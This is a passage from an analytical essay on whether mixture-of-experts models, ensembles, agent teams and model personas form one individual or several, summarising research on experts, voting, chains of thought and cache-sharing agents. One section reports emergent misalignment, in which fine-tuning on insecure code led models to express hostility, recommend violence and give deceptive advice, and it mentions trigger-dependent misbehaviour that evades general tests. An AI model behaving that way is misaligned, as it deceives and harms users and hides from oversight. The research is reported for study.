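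Zhou and colleagues collected texts in areas such as code, mathematics, medicine and Chinese, split each collection in half, and found the most important sixteenth of the neurons for each half. Across six models, two halves of the same collection agreed on 58 to 74 percent of these neurons, while different collections agreed on only 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent expected by chance. Part of this gap could come from vocabulary, since medical texts contain medical words, so they repeated the comparison using only the few tokens that occurred in every collection. The gap between the same subject and different subjects was still about 40 percentage points, so even the same word involves different neurons in different contexts.

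The neurons that matter for one subject, such as medicine, are spread unevenly among experts that also serve other subjects. Between 13 and 23 percent of the experts held most of the neurons that were important for a given subject and no other. The router also sent inputs on that subject to those experts more often.

When Zhou and colleagues removed the tenth of the neurons that mattered most for code, none of the six models could solve more than 0.4 percent of the problems in two programming tests. Removing a random tenth lowered their scores by at most 16 percentage points on any test, so the models need those neurons for programming. But the researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks that matched what they had removed. The removed set also included neurons that other subjects use, so we can't tell whether the damaged models could still do medicine.

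### How far the studies conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring in different places. Wang and colleagues recorded only the end of short questions in one format, so they could have found the same few experts active across subjects even if other experts specialise elsewhere in the text. Format matters a good deal. When Zhou and colleagues compared multiple-choice questions with longer texts on the same subject, the important neurons overlapped by only about 35 percent.

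Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) show in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* that, because the router is linear, two tokens with nearly the same hidden state must get nearly the same scores. A standing committee of experts may therefore reflect only what the hidden states have in common. They found that prompts on different topics can use almost identical experts while the model is reading and different ones once it starts to write. They also found that when different models solved the same mathematics question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60 percent, no more than for two unrelated questions, which doesn't fit the idea that certain experts specialize in mathematics.

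The findings of Herbst and colleagues and of Lasy and colleagues are harder to reconcile because both studied OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert by a single job, while Lasy and colleagues find around eleven kinds of feature behind each expert's selection. Both could be right if the router picks an expert for many reasons but the expert makes a large difference in only one kind of case. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by checking whether the one-sentence descriptions also cover the expert's many small contributions.

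Who is right matters less for whether such a model is a collective. An expert that closes brackets and one that handles eleven unrelated things both resemble Minsky's Grasp, because neither is useful alone. The bracket-closing expert has information, in the sense that its weights reflect the conventions of LaTeX, but it is hard to find a goal in it. If the user asked for the brackets to stay open, the request could reach the expert only as a change in its input *x*, and any change of plan would come from the whole network.

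### Votes

Each member of an ensemble gives a complete answer, and the system then chooses among the answers or combines them, whereas the router in a mixture-of-experts model has to select experts before any of them has produced output.

The simplest ensemble is a majority vote over several runs of one model. The runs use the same weights but differ because the software picks tokens partly at random. Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60 percent of the time. If its mistakes are independent from run to run, three runs all get a question right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two get it right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right 64.8 percent of the time, and more runs raise this further.

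But runs of one model are unlikely to be independent, because whatever misleads one run will tend to mislead the others. The model might instead have a 90 percent chance of answering correctly on 60 percent of the questions, and misread the other 40 percent so badly that its chance on those is only 15 percent. A single run still scores 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 60 percent on average.

| Runs voting | Independent mistakes | Shared misunderstandings |
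|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 64.8% | 60.8% |
| 11 | 75.3% | 60.1% |

In the second case, eleven runs are hardly better than one, because the vote removes occasional lucky successes on hard questions as well as occasional slips on easy ones. Repeating the same question to the same model can catch random slips, but it is a poor way to get a second opinion.

Models from different companies should differ more in their mistakes, which is the appeal of Perplexity's Model Council. They may still share some mistakes, since their makers train them on much of the same public text. Voting on the final answer also discards the reasons for it. Two runs can reach 42 by contradictory arguments and still be counted as agreeing.

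Some ensembles combine their members at every token, for example by averaging the probabilities they give to the next word, as in the linear pool of Lee and colleagues. This joins the members more closely than a vote does, because each has to continue a text that none would have written alone. But they share only the text, and each computes its own hidden states.

### Reading one another's answers

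In a team, the members read each other's answers before the system settles on one. Suppose three models each have an independent 60 percent chance of getting a question right at first. If they can always recognise a correct argument, the team fails only when all three start out wrong, which happens with probability 0.4³ = 0.064, so it is right 93.6 percent of the time. If a confident mistake always persuades them, the team is right only when all three start out right, which happens 21.6 percent of the time. If the second and third copy the first, the team is right 60 percent of the time.

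A majority vote would have given 64.8 percent in each of these cases. A vote uses a counting rule to aggregate what each member would have said alone. The result of a discussion also depends on how the members respond to one another, so nobody could work it out from their first answers.

This makes a team more like a group agent than an ensemble is, but mutual influence isn't enough to make it one. Three strangers arguing about the way to the station also influence one another, and they don't become a group agent. A team would need attitudes that it keeps and acts on, such as a plan that binds the members after the discussion ends. Anthropic's research system of June 2025 fell between an ensemble and a team, because its workers didn't read one another's findings but the lead agent read them all.

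### Four kinds of part

The word "part" refers to very different things in these systems. The last column of the table describes a less common kind of part, an expert that engineers train separately and later join to others.

| | Expert in an ordinary mixture | Member of an ensemble | Agent in a team | Expert joined later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can it do the task alone? | No | Yes | Often, if more slowly | In some methods before joining, but not as an expert |
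| Did it train alone? | No, with the router and the other experts | Different models did, but runs of one model share their training | Often it is a copy of its teammates | At least in part |
| Has it its own memory? | No, it keeps nothing from one token to the next | Yes, the text of its own run | Yes, its own context and sometimes its own files | Not once it has joined |
| Can it disagree? | Only as numbers that vanish into a sum | Yes, by a vote that anyone can read | Yes, and it can try to persuade the others | Only as numbers that vanish into a sum |

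The difference between mixture-of-experts models and ensembles is clearest when the parts disagree. One expert's output may make "basketball" more likely while another's makes it less likely, and the sum may slightly favour the word. The model passes on only this sum, so no minority opinion remains, though a researcher can recover each expert's contribution by recording it separately, as Herbst and colleagues did. When an ensemble votes, the runs that lose have still written out their answers.

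Losing a part also affects an ensemble differently from a mixture-of-experts model. If one model in an ensemble of three fails to respond, the other two can still vote. In the test by Wang and colleagues, disabling a few experts in one layer ruined the model, but many experts matter far less. Zhou and colleagues report that Qwen3 kept about 77 percent of its performance after half of its experts were deleted using another method, REAP. Firms also have some employees who are critical and others who matter far less, but unlike an expert, someone who leaves a firm can work elsewhere.

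Training history is a poor guide to whether the parts of a system can work independently. Seventeen runs of one model share a training history, yet each can finish a task alone. Experts with separate training histories can end up unable to do anything without each other.

### Experts that trained apart

In *Branch-Train-MiX* (2024), Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta described a way to make such experts. They trained copies of one language model separately, each on a different kind of material, such as mathematics or computer code. At this stage each copy was a complete model that could hold a conversation. They then made the copies' feed-forward networks the experts in a single mixture, averaged the remaining weights, including those for attention, and trained the result further so that a router could learn where to send each token.

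Before the merger, the copies could have formed an ensemble or a team. The merged model has one hidden state for each token and one set of attention layers, and it produces one answer. The former mathematics model is now a set of feed-forward networks, one in each layer, that can't produce a word without the rest of the model. Most of the weights in those networks came from separate training. The change in how the copies were connected turned several individuals into parts of one, as the integration view would predict.

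Engineers also do the reverse, called sparse upcycling, in which they copy a dense model's feed-forward network several times and train the copies further as experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suggest that this is why the experts in Mistral's Mixtral model show little specialisation.

FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, lets organisations contribute to a shared model without sharing their data. Each organisation trains an expert privately and contributes only the expert, which whoever runs the model can include or leave out without further training. The experts resemble citizens, who can emigrate, whereas Korsgaard thought the functions of a single body could never leave it. But an expert consists only of feed-forward weights, so it can't generate text without attention layers and a hidden state to process.

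## Several voices inside one language model

A whole language model can write dialogue for several characters, though a single expert in a mixture-of-experts model can't produce text by itself. If a user asks for a play, one set of weights will produce lines for a king, his brother and a messenger, and keep their opinions distinct. Some models also produce something like dialogue without being asked to, while working on arithmetic or chemistry questions.

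Evans and colleagues likened a reasoning model's chain of thought, its written working, to a debate. Their evidence came from Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* that the chain of thought contains perspectives with different personalities and expertise, and that the exchange among them improves the model's answers.

### Counting the voices

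Kim and colleagues gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and instruction following to two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to two chat models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B-IT, which share a base with the reasoning models but didn't have the same training in reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then counted four features of each model's working: questions that the text goes on to answer, shifts to a different approach, conflicts ("Wait, that can't be right"), and reconciliations of conflicting views.

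A long text will contain more of everything, so Kim and colleagues adjusted for length with the formula

*Y* = β + γ log(length) + μ

where *Y* is 1 if a text shows the behaviour more than once and 0 if it doesn't, and μ is a separate constant for each problem. The gap between a reasoning model and its partner, on the same problem and at the same length, is β.

| Behaviour | DeepSeek-R1 compared with DeepSeek-V3 | QwQ-32B compared with Qwen-2.5-32B-IT |
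|---|---|---|
| Questions and answers | +34.5 points | +45.9 points |
| Shifts of perspective | +21.3 points | +37.8 points |
| Reconciliations | +19.1 points | +34.4 points |

They report more conflict only for QwQ-32B, by 29.3 points. Model size made little difference, since chat models with 8 billion to 671 billion parameters rarely showed these behaviours. DeepSeek-R1 showed them more on hard problems, such as graduate-level science, than on simple logic.

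Gemini also estimated how many perspectives each text contained, described each perspective's expertise and filled in a short personality questionnaire on its behalf. It found five perspectives in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on a chemistry problem, including a planner, an expert who recalls similar reactions and a sceptical checker. It found seven in the model's reasoning as it rewrote the sentence "I flung my hatred into the burning fire", including one that objected that a proposed wording added an idea. It found only one in DeepSeek-V3's text on the same task. The reasoning models' perspectives generally differed more from one another in agreeableness and anxiety than the chat models' did, but less in conscientiousness.

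### Adding more conversation

To find out whether conversation helps a model reason, Kim and colleagues changed the amount of it. They used a small model with 8 billion parameters, distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which means that it learned from the larger model's output. A separate program had broken its hidden state into 32,768 features, and they chose one that responds to words such as "Oh!" when a speaker is surprised or has just realised something. At every token they added this feature's direction *d* to the hidden state *h*, multiplied by a strength *s*:

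*h*′ = *h* + *s* × *d*

The model then played Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players given 25, 30, 3 and 4 can reach 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Without any change, the model solved 27.1 percent of 1,024 problems. It solved 54.8 percent at a strength of +10 and 23.8 percent at −10.

These results show that the feature can affect the answers, which counting alone could not show. But strengthening it raised accuracy by 27.7 points, while reversing it lowered accuracy by only 3.3, so the unaltered model doesn't seem to depend on it much. Most of the gain also appears to be specific to this feature, since randomly chosen conversational features improved accuracy by only about 4 points more than random features of other kinds.

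A longer search may explain part of the gain. In one problem the model had to make 75 from 46, 54, 52 and 77. After a few lines, the unaltered model submitted a wrong equation containing numbers it hadn't been given, such as 2.5. The altered model tried one combination after another, saying "Wait" each time, until it reached (46 + 54) + (52 − 77). Trying more combinations solves more of these puzzles, with or without an internal argument. Kim and colleagues adjusted for length when they compared behaviours, but the accuracy test they describe adjusts only for the problem. They estimate that less than a quarter of the feature's effect on accuracy came through habits such as checking results and setting subgoals. The rest, which they call the direct effect, could include anything they didn't measure.

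They also used reinforcement learning to train Qwen-2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, on Countdown. The reward was 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the correct format, with nothing for dialogue. Over 250 steps, accuracy rose from near zero to about 58 percent, and questions and conflicts became more common. Perspective shifts increased until about step 160 and then declined, and reconciliations hardly increased. By step 120 the model was writing remarks such as "Again no luck" and "Maybe we can try using negative numbers", and Gemini identified two characters in the text.

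In another experiment, some models were first trained on dialogues between two, three or four named characters, and others on one voice solving the same problems. After 40 steps of reinforcement learning, the dialogue group of Qwen models solved about 38 percent of problems and the monologue group 28 percent. With Llama-3.2-3B, a model of similar size, the figures at step 150 were 40 and 18 percent. It is unclear whether the lead lasts, because the dialogue group ends at a higher level according to the main text, but the two groups eventually converge according to a caption. The lead may also not be due only to the number of speakers. The characters in the dialogues made mistakes and corrected one another, whereas the sample monologue goes straight to the answer, so the dialogue group may have benefited from seeing how to recover from a mistake.

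### One thinker or several?

The findings on the number of voices depend on Gemini's judgement, so Kim and colleagues tested it on 1,196 human debates. They removed the speakers' names, joined the speeches into one text and asked Gemini who had said what. It assigned 82 percent of the words to the right person when there were two speakers, 76 percent with three and 69 percent with four. These are good results, since assigning every word to one speaker would score 50 percent in an evenly divided debate between two people and 25 percent with four.

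But every debate in the test had at least two speakers, so the test shows that Gemini can tell real speakers apart, but not whether it would also split one person thinking aloud into several. Someone looking for her keys might say, "They're in my coat. No, I wore the other one. Did I leave them at work?" She asks a question, changes her approach and contradicts herself, and Gemini was counting all three. The researchers could have tested for this by giving it diaries or recordings of people solving puzzles alone.

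The descriptions of the voices also suggest a single thinker. The five perspectives on the chemistry problem are planning, remembering, visualising, checking and making the final choice, all of which one chemist does in turn. As Johnson says about homunculi, a list of functions isn't a list of parts. The word "we" in the Countdown text is also weak evidence of several thinkers, because mathematicians often write "we" when they work alone.

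Dialogue could still be useful to a single thinker. Someone who has to write an objection in another voice may notice mistakes she would otherwise miss, just as Minsky used an imaginary rival to stay awake. The experimental results fit this explanation at least as well as they fit the idea of a group of thinkers. Kim and colleagues explicitly do not choose between a simulated group and a single mind that simulates one.

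The machine-learning conference ICML lists *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* in its 2026 programme, but no independent group seems to have repeated the experiments yet. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wondered in his newsletter Import AI (2026) why researchers at Google hadn't tested Google's own models. The reinforcement-learning experiments used only very small models and two kinds of task, so repeating them on larger models would be especially useful.

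### The model as an actor

A model that can write in several voices might be more like an actor than a committee. In *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023), Murray Shanahan and two colleagues compare a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre, who discovers the character while playing it. On their account, the model maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far and narrows that range as the conversation continues. They call the characters simulacra, a term they take from a 2022 essay by a writer known as Janus.

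We can picture this with a simple formula, though no model need literally calculate it:

*P*(next word) = Σ *P*(character) × *P*(next word given that character)

Suppose a letter begins "Dear Sir, your kettle has", and the writer is equally likely to be a furious customer or a delighted one. The furious customer would write "ruined" next with probability 0.08, and the delighted one with probability 0.002. The model should give "ruined" a probability of 0.5 × 0.08 + 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.041. If "ruined" does come next, the probability that the writer is the furious customer rises to 0.04 ÷ 0.041, or about 98 percent.

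The formula has the same form as the linear pool of Lee and colleagues, which combines the probabilities of several agents. That doesn't mean the kettle letter has two authors, just as a detective's uncertainty about which of four suspects committed a crime doesn't mean there were four criminals.

Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, use a similar idea to explain why AI assistants might behave like humans. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters from the text it first trains on, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. A user talking to an AI assistant is then talking to something like a character in a story the model is writing. This would explain why the character sometimes talks as if it were human. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives an example in which Claude promised the company's staff that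 it would bring them their snacks itself, dressed in a blue blazer and red tie.

An actor has goals of his own, such as getting paid, but it is unclear whether a model has any apart from those of the character it plays. *The persona selection model* (Marks et al.) describes a range of views on this. At one end is the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, in which an outer agent uses the Assistant as a puppet. If that is right, there are at least two agents, and a user who knows the Assistant well may know little about the other. At the opposite end, there is no outer agent behind the character.

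### Narrow training, broad effects

It seems hard to change one part of a language model's behaviour and leave the rest as it was. If the network contained several independent agents, we would expect this to be possible, just as a firm can teach its programmers to cut corners without making its canteen staff cruel.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of computer code with security holes. The model then expressed hostility to humans, recommended violence and gave deceptive advice when asked about things unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment. Beckmann and Butlin report that Betley found it by chance, when he asked a model he was training for another purpose about its own alignment. Training on secure code didn't have this effect. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training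 on the same faulty code mostly didn't either when the code was presented as material for a security course. The intention behind the code therefore seems to matter more than the code itself.

The same paper traces the broad effect to a few directions in the hidden state that four unrelated kinds of harmful training share, and that exist in the model before any of this training. When the researchers removed these directions throughout training, broad misalignment fell from 27.7 percent to zero. When they added the directions to a model that had received no harmful training, misalignment rose to as much as 45.4 percent. Splitting a fixed amount of bad data among more subjects also strengthened the effect. This makes sense if the model is doing something like inferring a character. Someone who gives bad medical advice may just know little about medicine, but someone who gives bad advice about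 medicine, money and sport probably means harm.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched for the origin of such features in a million web documents of the kind used in the first stage of training. The best matches were stories about villains, domination and harmful acts. In four models, strengthening a single feature could make as many as 62 percent of answers misaligned, and adjusting features made misaligned models behave almost normally again.

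This is good evidence that a model's behaviour in very different subjects has a common source, but it doesn't show that the source is an agent. A drug in a town's water supply would change everybody in the town, but the residents would still be separate people. The experiments do count against the view that a model is made of independent agents, each in charge of its own subject.

Other results complicate the picture of a single villainous character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026), Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko trained versions of one model on six kinds of harmful material. Some versions behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned, while others behaved badly but described themselves as aligned. The second group suggests that training can change conduct and self-description separately, but it isn't evidence of two agents, since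 a single agent can misdescribe itself. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that misbehave only when certain words or contexts are present, and pass general tests. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that harmful training also damages a model's ability to keep characters distinct. If so, part of the broad effect comes from characters blurring together rather than from a new one taking over.

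### Network, conversation or character

The phone assistant could therefore be a single individual in at least three senses. The individual could be the network, which is the same in every conversation. It could be one conversation, as Beckmann and Butlin are inclined to think when they consider how much information attention carries from one token to the next. Or it could be a character, which may last for only part of a conversation or reappear in many.

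Beckmann and Butlin use "persona" to mean a stable profile of beliefs, values and traits that we can recognise when it returns, rather than a passing role. They cite a study by Christina Lu and colleagues, who had three models play 275 roles and recorded the average hidden state for each. In one model, four directions accounted for 70 percent of the variation among the roles. In the other two, it took 8 and 19 directions. The main direction ran from roles close to the trained Assistant, such as teacher and librarian, to roles such as ghost and demon.

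Lu and colleagues also followed a conversation in which a user gradually pressed a model to talk about its own experience. The model drifted away from the Assistant end until it claimed to be conscious, a persona that Chalmers calls Aura. Beckmann and Butlin edited the stored keys and values from the model's earlier replies, moving them about 15 percent along this direction. When asked "who are you?", the model had called itself a ghost in the machine ten times out of ten before the edit, but afterwards it called itself a language model every time. The persona evidently persists partly because the model attends to its own earlier states.

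If the conversation is the individual, Aura is the same mind as the Assistant after a change of personality. Beckmann and Butlin compare this to Phineas Gage, the railway worker whose character changed after an iron rod went through his head. We still regard Gage as one man, and Aura, like him, has access to what came before. If the character is the individual, Aura is someone new who starts with the Assistant's memories.

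The character could also be the same individual in every conversation where it appears. A user who loses her account and then gets the same model to produce Aura again may well feel that she has found an old friend, although Aura remembers nothing about her. On this view, however, Aura could believe a piece of news in one conversation and its opposite in another at the same time. Beckmann and Butlin think this is no stranger than a person believing different things at different times. But a person can usually notice that she has changed her mind, whereas Aura in one conversation has no access to what it believes in the other.

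This makes it doubtful that the voices in a chain of thought are several individuals. They belong to one network and one conversation, and they are probably too shallow to be separate personas. Beckmann and Butlin report that an Assistant playing Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model that researchers have pushed more deeply into the character doesn't. A sceptical checker who speaks for two sentences about a chemical bond seems more like the Assistant playing a role.

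Researchers could test this by looking for separate preferences. Gilg and colleagues found a direction in the hidden state that indicates how much a model's current persona likes a task. When the model plays the Assistant, activation along this direction is high for creative writing and low for writing a fraudulent email, but it becomes high for the email when the model plays an evil persona. If the planner and the checker had separate goals, activation for the same step might change as one voice gave way to the other. Kim and colleagues found that making a model's reasoning more conversational activated several hundred more features related to personality and expertise, but they didn't test whether the voices wanted different things.

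## Communication between agents compared with communication inside a model

The voices in a chain of thought share one network and one record of the conversation. Each agent in a team has its own context, and the agents mostly communicate by sending text. On the integration view, this is a reason to count the voices as one individual and the team as several. We can measure the difference in communication because engineers publish the sizes of their models.

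### What a layer and a token can carry

DeepSeek-V3's published configuration gives it a hidden state of 7,168 numbers for each token and a vocabulary of about 129,000 tokens. At 16 bits per number, one layer can pass the next layer up to

7,168 × 16 = 114,688 bits

for every token. Agents that communicate in text send tokens, and one token carries at most 17 bits, because 17 yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out any item on a list of 131,072 (2¹⁷). The channel between layers is therefore about 6,700 times as wide as a token.

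Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate a much smaller advantage for internal states over text, a factor of 377 for a model with 8 billion parameters. This implies about 1.6 usable bits for each number in the hidden state, a tenth of the 16 bits it occupies.

Both figures are capacities, which a channel reaches only if every possible signal is equally likely and each one means something different. Text falls far short of this. If a model reads "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" and gives "8" a probability of 0.95, writing "8" conveys only log₂(1/0.95), or about 0.07 bits. Hidden states also fall far short of their capacity, because each layer mostly passes on what it received with a small addition, and a change in the last digit of one number rarely affects the output.

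The text a model has read also limits how much information its hidden states can contain. The weights are the same for every text, so hidden states can differ only because the text differs, and a text of 1,000 tokens supplies at most 17,000 bits. The hidden state of a single token has room for everything in a text of about 6,700 tokens, so 1,000 tokens supply only enough information to fill a small part of it.

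### Recomputing the hidden state

This limit poses a problem for separating individuals by bandwidth. Suppose a model in New York has read a contract and written two pages of notes, and engineers start a copy of it in Texas. If they give the copy the same instructions, contract and notes in the same order, it will compute the same hidden states, keys and values, so a few hundred thousand bits of text are enough to reproduce billions of bits of internal state.

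*Swarm Telepathy* (2026) describes ordinary communication between agents as the sender passing on its prompt and output, which the receiver runs through its own network. According to *Agent Primitives* (2026), a model's next token depends on the earlier text only through the stored keys and values, called the cache. A receiver that is a copy of the sender is therefore in the same position as the sender once it has rebuilt the cache. Zou and colleagues similarly prove that an agent gives the same output whether it receives its predecessor's cache or takes the predecessor's output directly as input. Sending the cache saves the receiver some computation but gives it no new information. Likewise, someone checking 347 × 268 on a second calculator needs to enter only the problem, not the carried digits.

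The match isn't perfect, because computers round. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Processors add thousands of numbers in an order that can depend on what else they are doing. The differences are usually negligible, but if two words are almost equally likely, rounding can change which one is chosen, and the two copies then write different texts.

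People can't recompute one another's states in this way. A colleague has a different brain and a different past, so a sentence that expresses your thought doesn't put her in your state of mind. Haugeland's measure works well for her because the sentence is all she gets, but it works less well for copies of one model. If a user goes to lunch mid-conversation, the company may delete the cache and rebuild it from the text on another machine when she returns. The second machine received only text, yet few people would say that the user is now talking to a different individual.

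### What agents lose

The argument applies only if the receiver has the same weights and the whole transcript, and most teams don't work like that. In Anthropic's research system, each worker reads a great deal and sends the lead agent its findings. Suppose a worker reads 50,000 tokens about hotels and returns 500. At 17 bits per token, this reduces up to 850,000 bits to at most 8,500. If nobody told the worker that the traveller uses a wheelchair, it may well not mention the four steps at a hotel's front door, and the lead agent cannot recover that detail.

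Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state the loss formally. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* everything that a single agent would have in its context, and *M* the messages that a team produces from *C*. Then

I(*Y*; *C*) ≥ I(*Y*; *M*)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. The reason is simple. Anyone who has *C* can write *M* for herself and then do whatever the reader of *M* would have done, so she can't do worse than that reader.

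An agent also sometimes cannot judge alone what to leave out. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) gives an example that can be illustrated with coins. Three agents each see one toss, and the answer is "yes" if the number of heads is odd. Anyone who sees only one or two of the coins still has an even chance of guessing wrong, but seeing all three gives the answer. An agent that reports only what seems informative would therefore not report its toss.

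Different weights cause another kind of loss, because two models that read the same text turn it into different hidden states. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) explains that copies of one model can use each other's caches directly, but different models usually need a learned translation. According to *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026), agents use text because it is the only representation all models share. Even copies of one model produce different hidden states from the same text if their instructions differ. When a copy is instructed to look for mistakes, for example, attention carries that instruction into the hidden states of everything it reads afterwards.

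Copies also diverge as soon as they write. Like separate runs in an ensemble, two copies with the same transcript soon produce different sentences, and each then has text the other lacks. They can fix this by reading everything the others write, but the total reading grows steeply with the number of copies. If the household assistant and its seventeen copies each wrote 1,000 tokens, each would have to read 17,000. Together they would read 306,000 tokens to share the 18,000 they wrote, which is why teams tend to use summaries.

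### Passing caches instead of text

Several designs from 2025 and 2026 have agents pass each other internal states instead of text. In LatentMAS, by Zou and colleagues, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver work in sequence, and only the solver writes text. Each of the other three takes the hidden state from its last layer, adjusts it with a fixed matrix so that it resembles an ordinary input, and feeds it back in as if it were the next token, for up to 80 steps. The next agent then puts its predecessor's cache in front of its own and continues.

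Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS, in which agents pass caches instead of text, on nine sets of problems in mathematics, science, common sense and programming. They report accuracy up to 14.6 percent higher than that of single agents and text-based teams, with 71 to 84 percent fewer output tokens and answers about four times as fast. Accuracy improved much less on easy questions. On one set of school science questions, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 95.6 percent alone, 99.1 percent as a team exchanging text, and 98.8 percent as a team passing caches. The text team used 2,085 tokens per question, and the cache team used 490.

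Different models need an adapter to share caches. This is a small trained network that translates one model's cache into the other's. An earlier design, Cache-to-Cache, translated token by token, so both models had to have read the same text. Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026), in *Latent Cache Flow*, trained an adapter to send a compressed summary of what the receiver doesn't already have. The adapter took up 13 megabytes, compared with 956 for Cache-to-Cache, and in early experiments it could be more accurate than Cache-to-Cache when both models had the same text. When their texts differed, it was 8.5 times as fast as writing messages and produced 23 percent more exactly correct answers. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) describes another method that writes into a receiving model's cache, and it leaves the weights of both models unchanged.

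A message can raise the receiver's score even if the receiver doesn't use what the sender knew. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested LatentMAS-style systems for this by comparing the receiver's accuracy with the proper message, with no message, and with a message of similar length that the sender had produced for a different problem. On a set of mathematics problems, the proper message raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 15 percentage points. The message about the wrong problem raised it by 8.33 points, so only the remaining 6.67 came from what the sender had worked out about the problem being solved.

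On easier arithmetic problems, the message seemed to have little effect on the same model, lowering its accuracy by 1 point. But a message about the wrong problem lowered its accuracy by 6.17 points, and the right content recovered 5.17 of them. With a model twice the size, both effects reversed. The arithmetic tests covered only 100 and 60 problems, so the exact figures may not hold up, but the method shows why capacity is a poor guide. Zhang and Emu also cite work in which a compressed cache did as well as the full one or better. *When Less Latent Leads to Better Relay* (2026) describes such a compressed design, developed because full caches had become so large. *Augment the Cache* reports a controlled study by Wenzel (2026) in which communicating through internal states worked as well as text but never better.

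### When a team stops being a team

LatentMAS calls its planner and solver separate agents, but they have the same weights, and the solver starts from a cache that already contains the planner's work. This is almost the same as giving one model the instruction "now criticise the plan" halfway through a conversation. The main difference is that each new agent processes its instructions before it receives its predecessor's cache, so the earlier work doesn't affect how it processes them. *Agent Primitives*, which joins caches in a similar way, renumbers the positions so that the model treats the result as one continuous text. If, like Beckmann and Butlin, we identify the individual with the model as it runs within one conversation, LatentMAS is a single individual that fills four roles.

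Workers that run at the same time are harder to classify. In *Hogwild! Inference* (2025), Gleb Rodionov and colleagues run several copies of one model in parallel with a shared cache. Each copy writes its own text and attends to the others' tokens as well as its own. A copy can't see the others' tenth tokens while it writes its own tenth, but it can see them before it writes its eleventh. Reasoning models could do this without further training. *Cache Merging as a Convergent Replicated State for Multi-Agent Latent Reasoning* (2026) also combines several agents' caches into one state. The order in which the caches arrive doesn't change the result, and duplicates don't count twice. In a chain such as LatentMAS, by contrast, the first agent affects all the others.

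Simon's method divides a system at its weak links, so it would not separate workers that share a cache, since each reads the others' tokens in the same way as its own earlier ones. The workers are still less unified than one network processing one token. A mixture-of-experts model adds its experts' outputs into one hidden state, whereas two workers can write "yes" and "no" in the shared cache, and nothing in the cache forces them to resolve the disagreement. They will have to resolve it if the system must give the user one answer. But if each worker controls its own web browser, the disagreement may never be resolved, and two agents could then share nearly all their information and still pursue different plans.

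An adapter gives two different models a wide channel for communication, but each model keeps its own weights and context, and the adapter sends only what it has learned to send. This is more like a very efficient letter than a shared state. A wide channel is therefore not enough to make two different models one, and two copies of the same model don't need a wide channel to be in the same state.

### Single agents and teams on equal budgets

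If a group's members really do form something greater than themselves, we might expect the group to perform better than one member with the same resources. Many published comparisons can't show this because the team does more computing. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out how much more. If *K* agents debate for *T* rounds and each reads the others' latest answers, the debate uses as many tokens as

*KT* + (*T* − 1) *K*(*K* − 1) *r*

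separate answers from one agent, where *r* is the share of an answer's tokens that the agent writes and doesn't merely read. With five agents, two rounds, a question of 100 tokens and answers of 400, *r* is 0.8, and the debate costs as much as 10 + 20 × 0.8 = 26 answers.

He then re-examined nine published studies. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single attempt by one model and there was also a result for a vote over several independent attempts. In 53 of these, the team did no better than the vote. Over all the comparisons with votes or equal budgets, teams were on average 4.2 percentage points behind. In one of the studies, by Choi and colleagues, a single attempt was right 67.0 percent of the time across 14 combinations of model and test, a debate among five agents 71.5 percent, and a majority vote over five answers 74.7 percent. The vote used the debaters' own opening answers, so the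 team would have done better to vote on those answers without debating.

In a simple model, discussion can make agents less accurate. Suppose that in each round a wrong agent becomes right with probability *a*, and a right agent becomes wrong with probability *b*. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi shows that accuracy then moves towards *a*/(*a* + *b*), whatever its starting value. If *a* is 0.2 and *b* is 0.1, this limit is two thirds. Agents that start at 60 percent rise to 62 after one round, and agents that start at 80 percent fall to 76. Stronger models would then gain less from debate than weaker ones, unless they are also better at resisting bad arguments.

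Tran and Kiela made the budgets equal in advance. They used questions that require several linked facts, such as who founded the company that bought the studio that made a certain film. They counted thinking tokens, which leave out the prompt and the final answer, and gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same allowance. These are average scores over four models and two sets of questions, for the single agent and two of the teams:

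| Thinking tokens | Single agent | Workers in sequence | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 500 | 39.0% | 37.6% | 38.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 2,000 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 40.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

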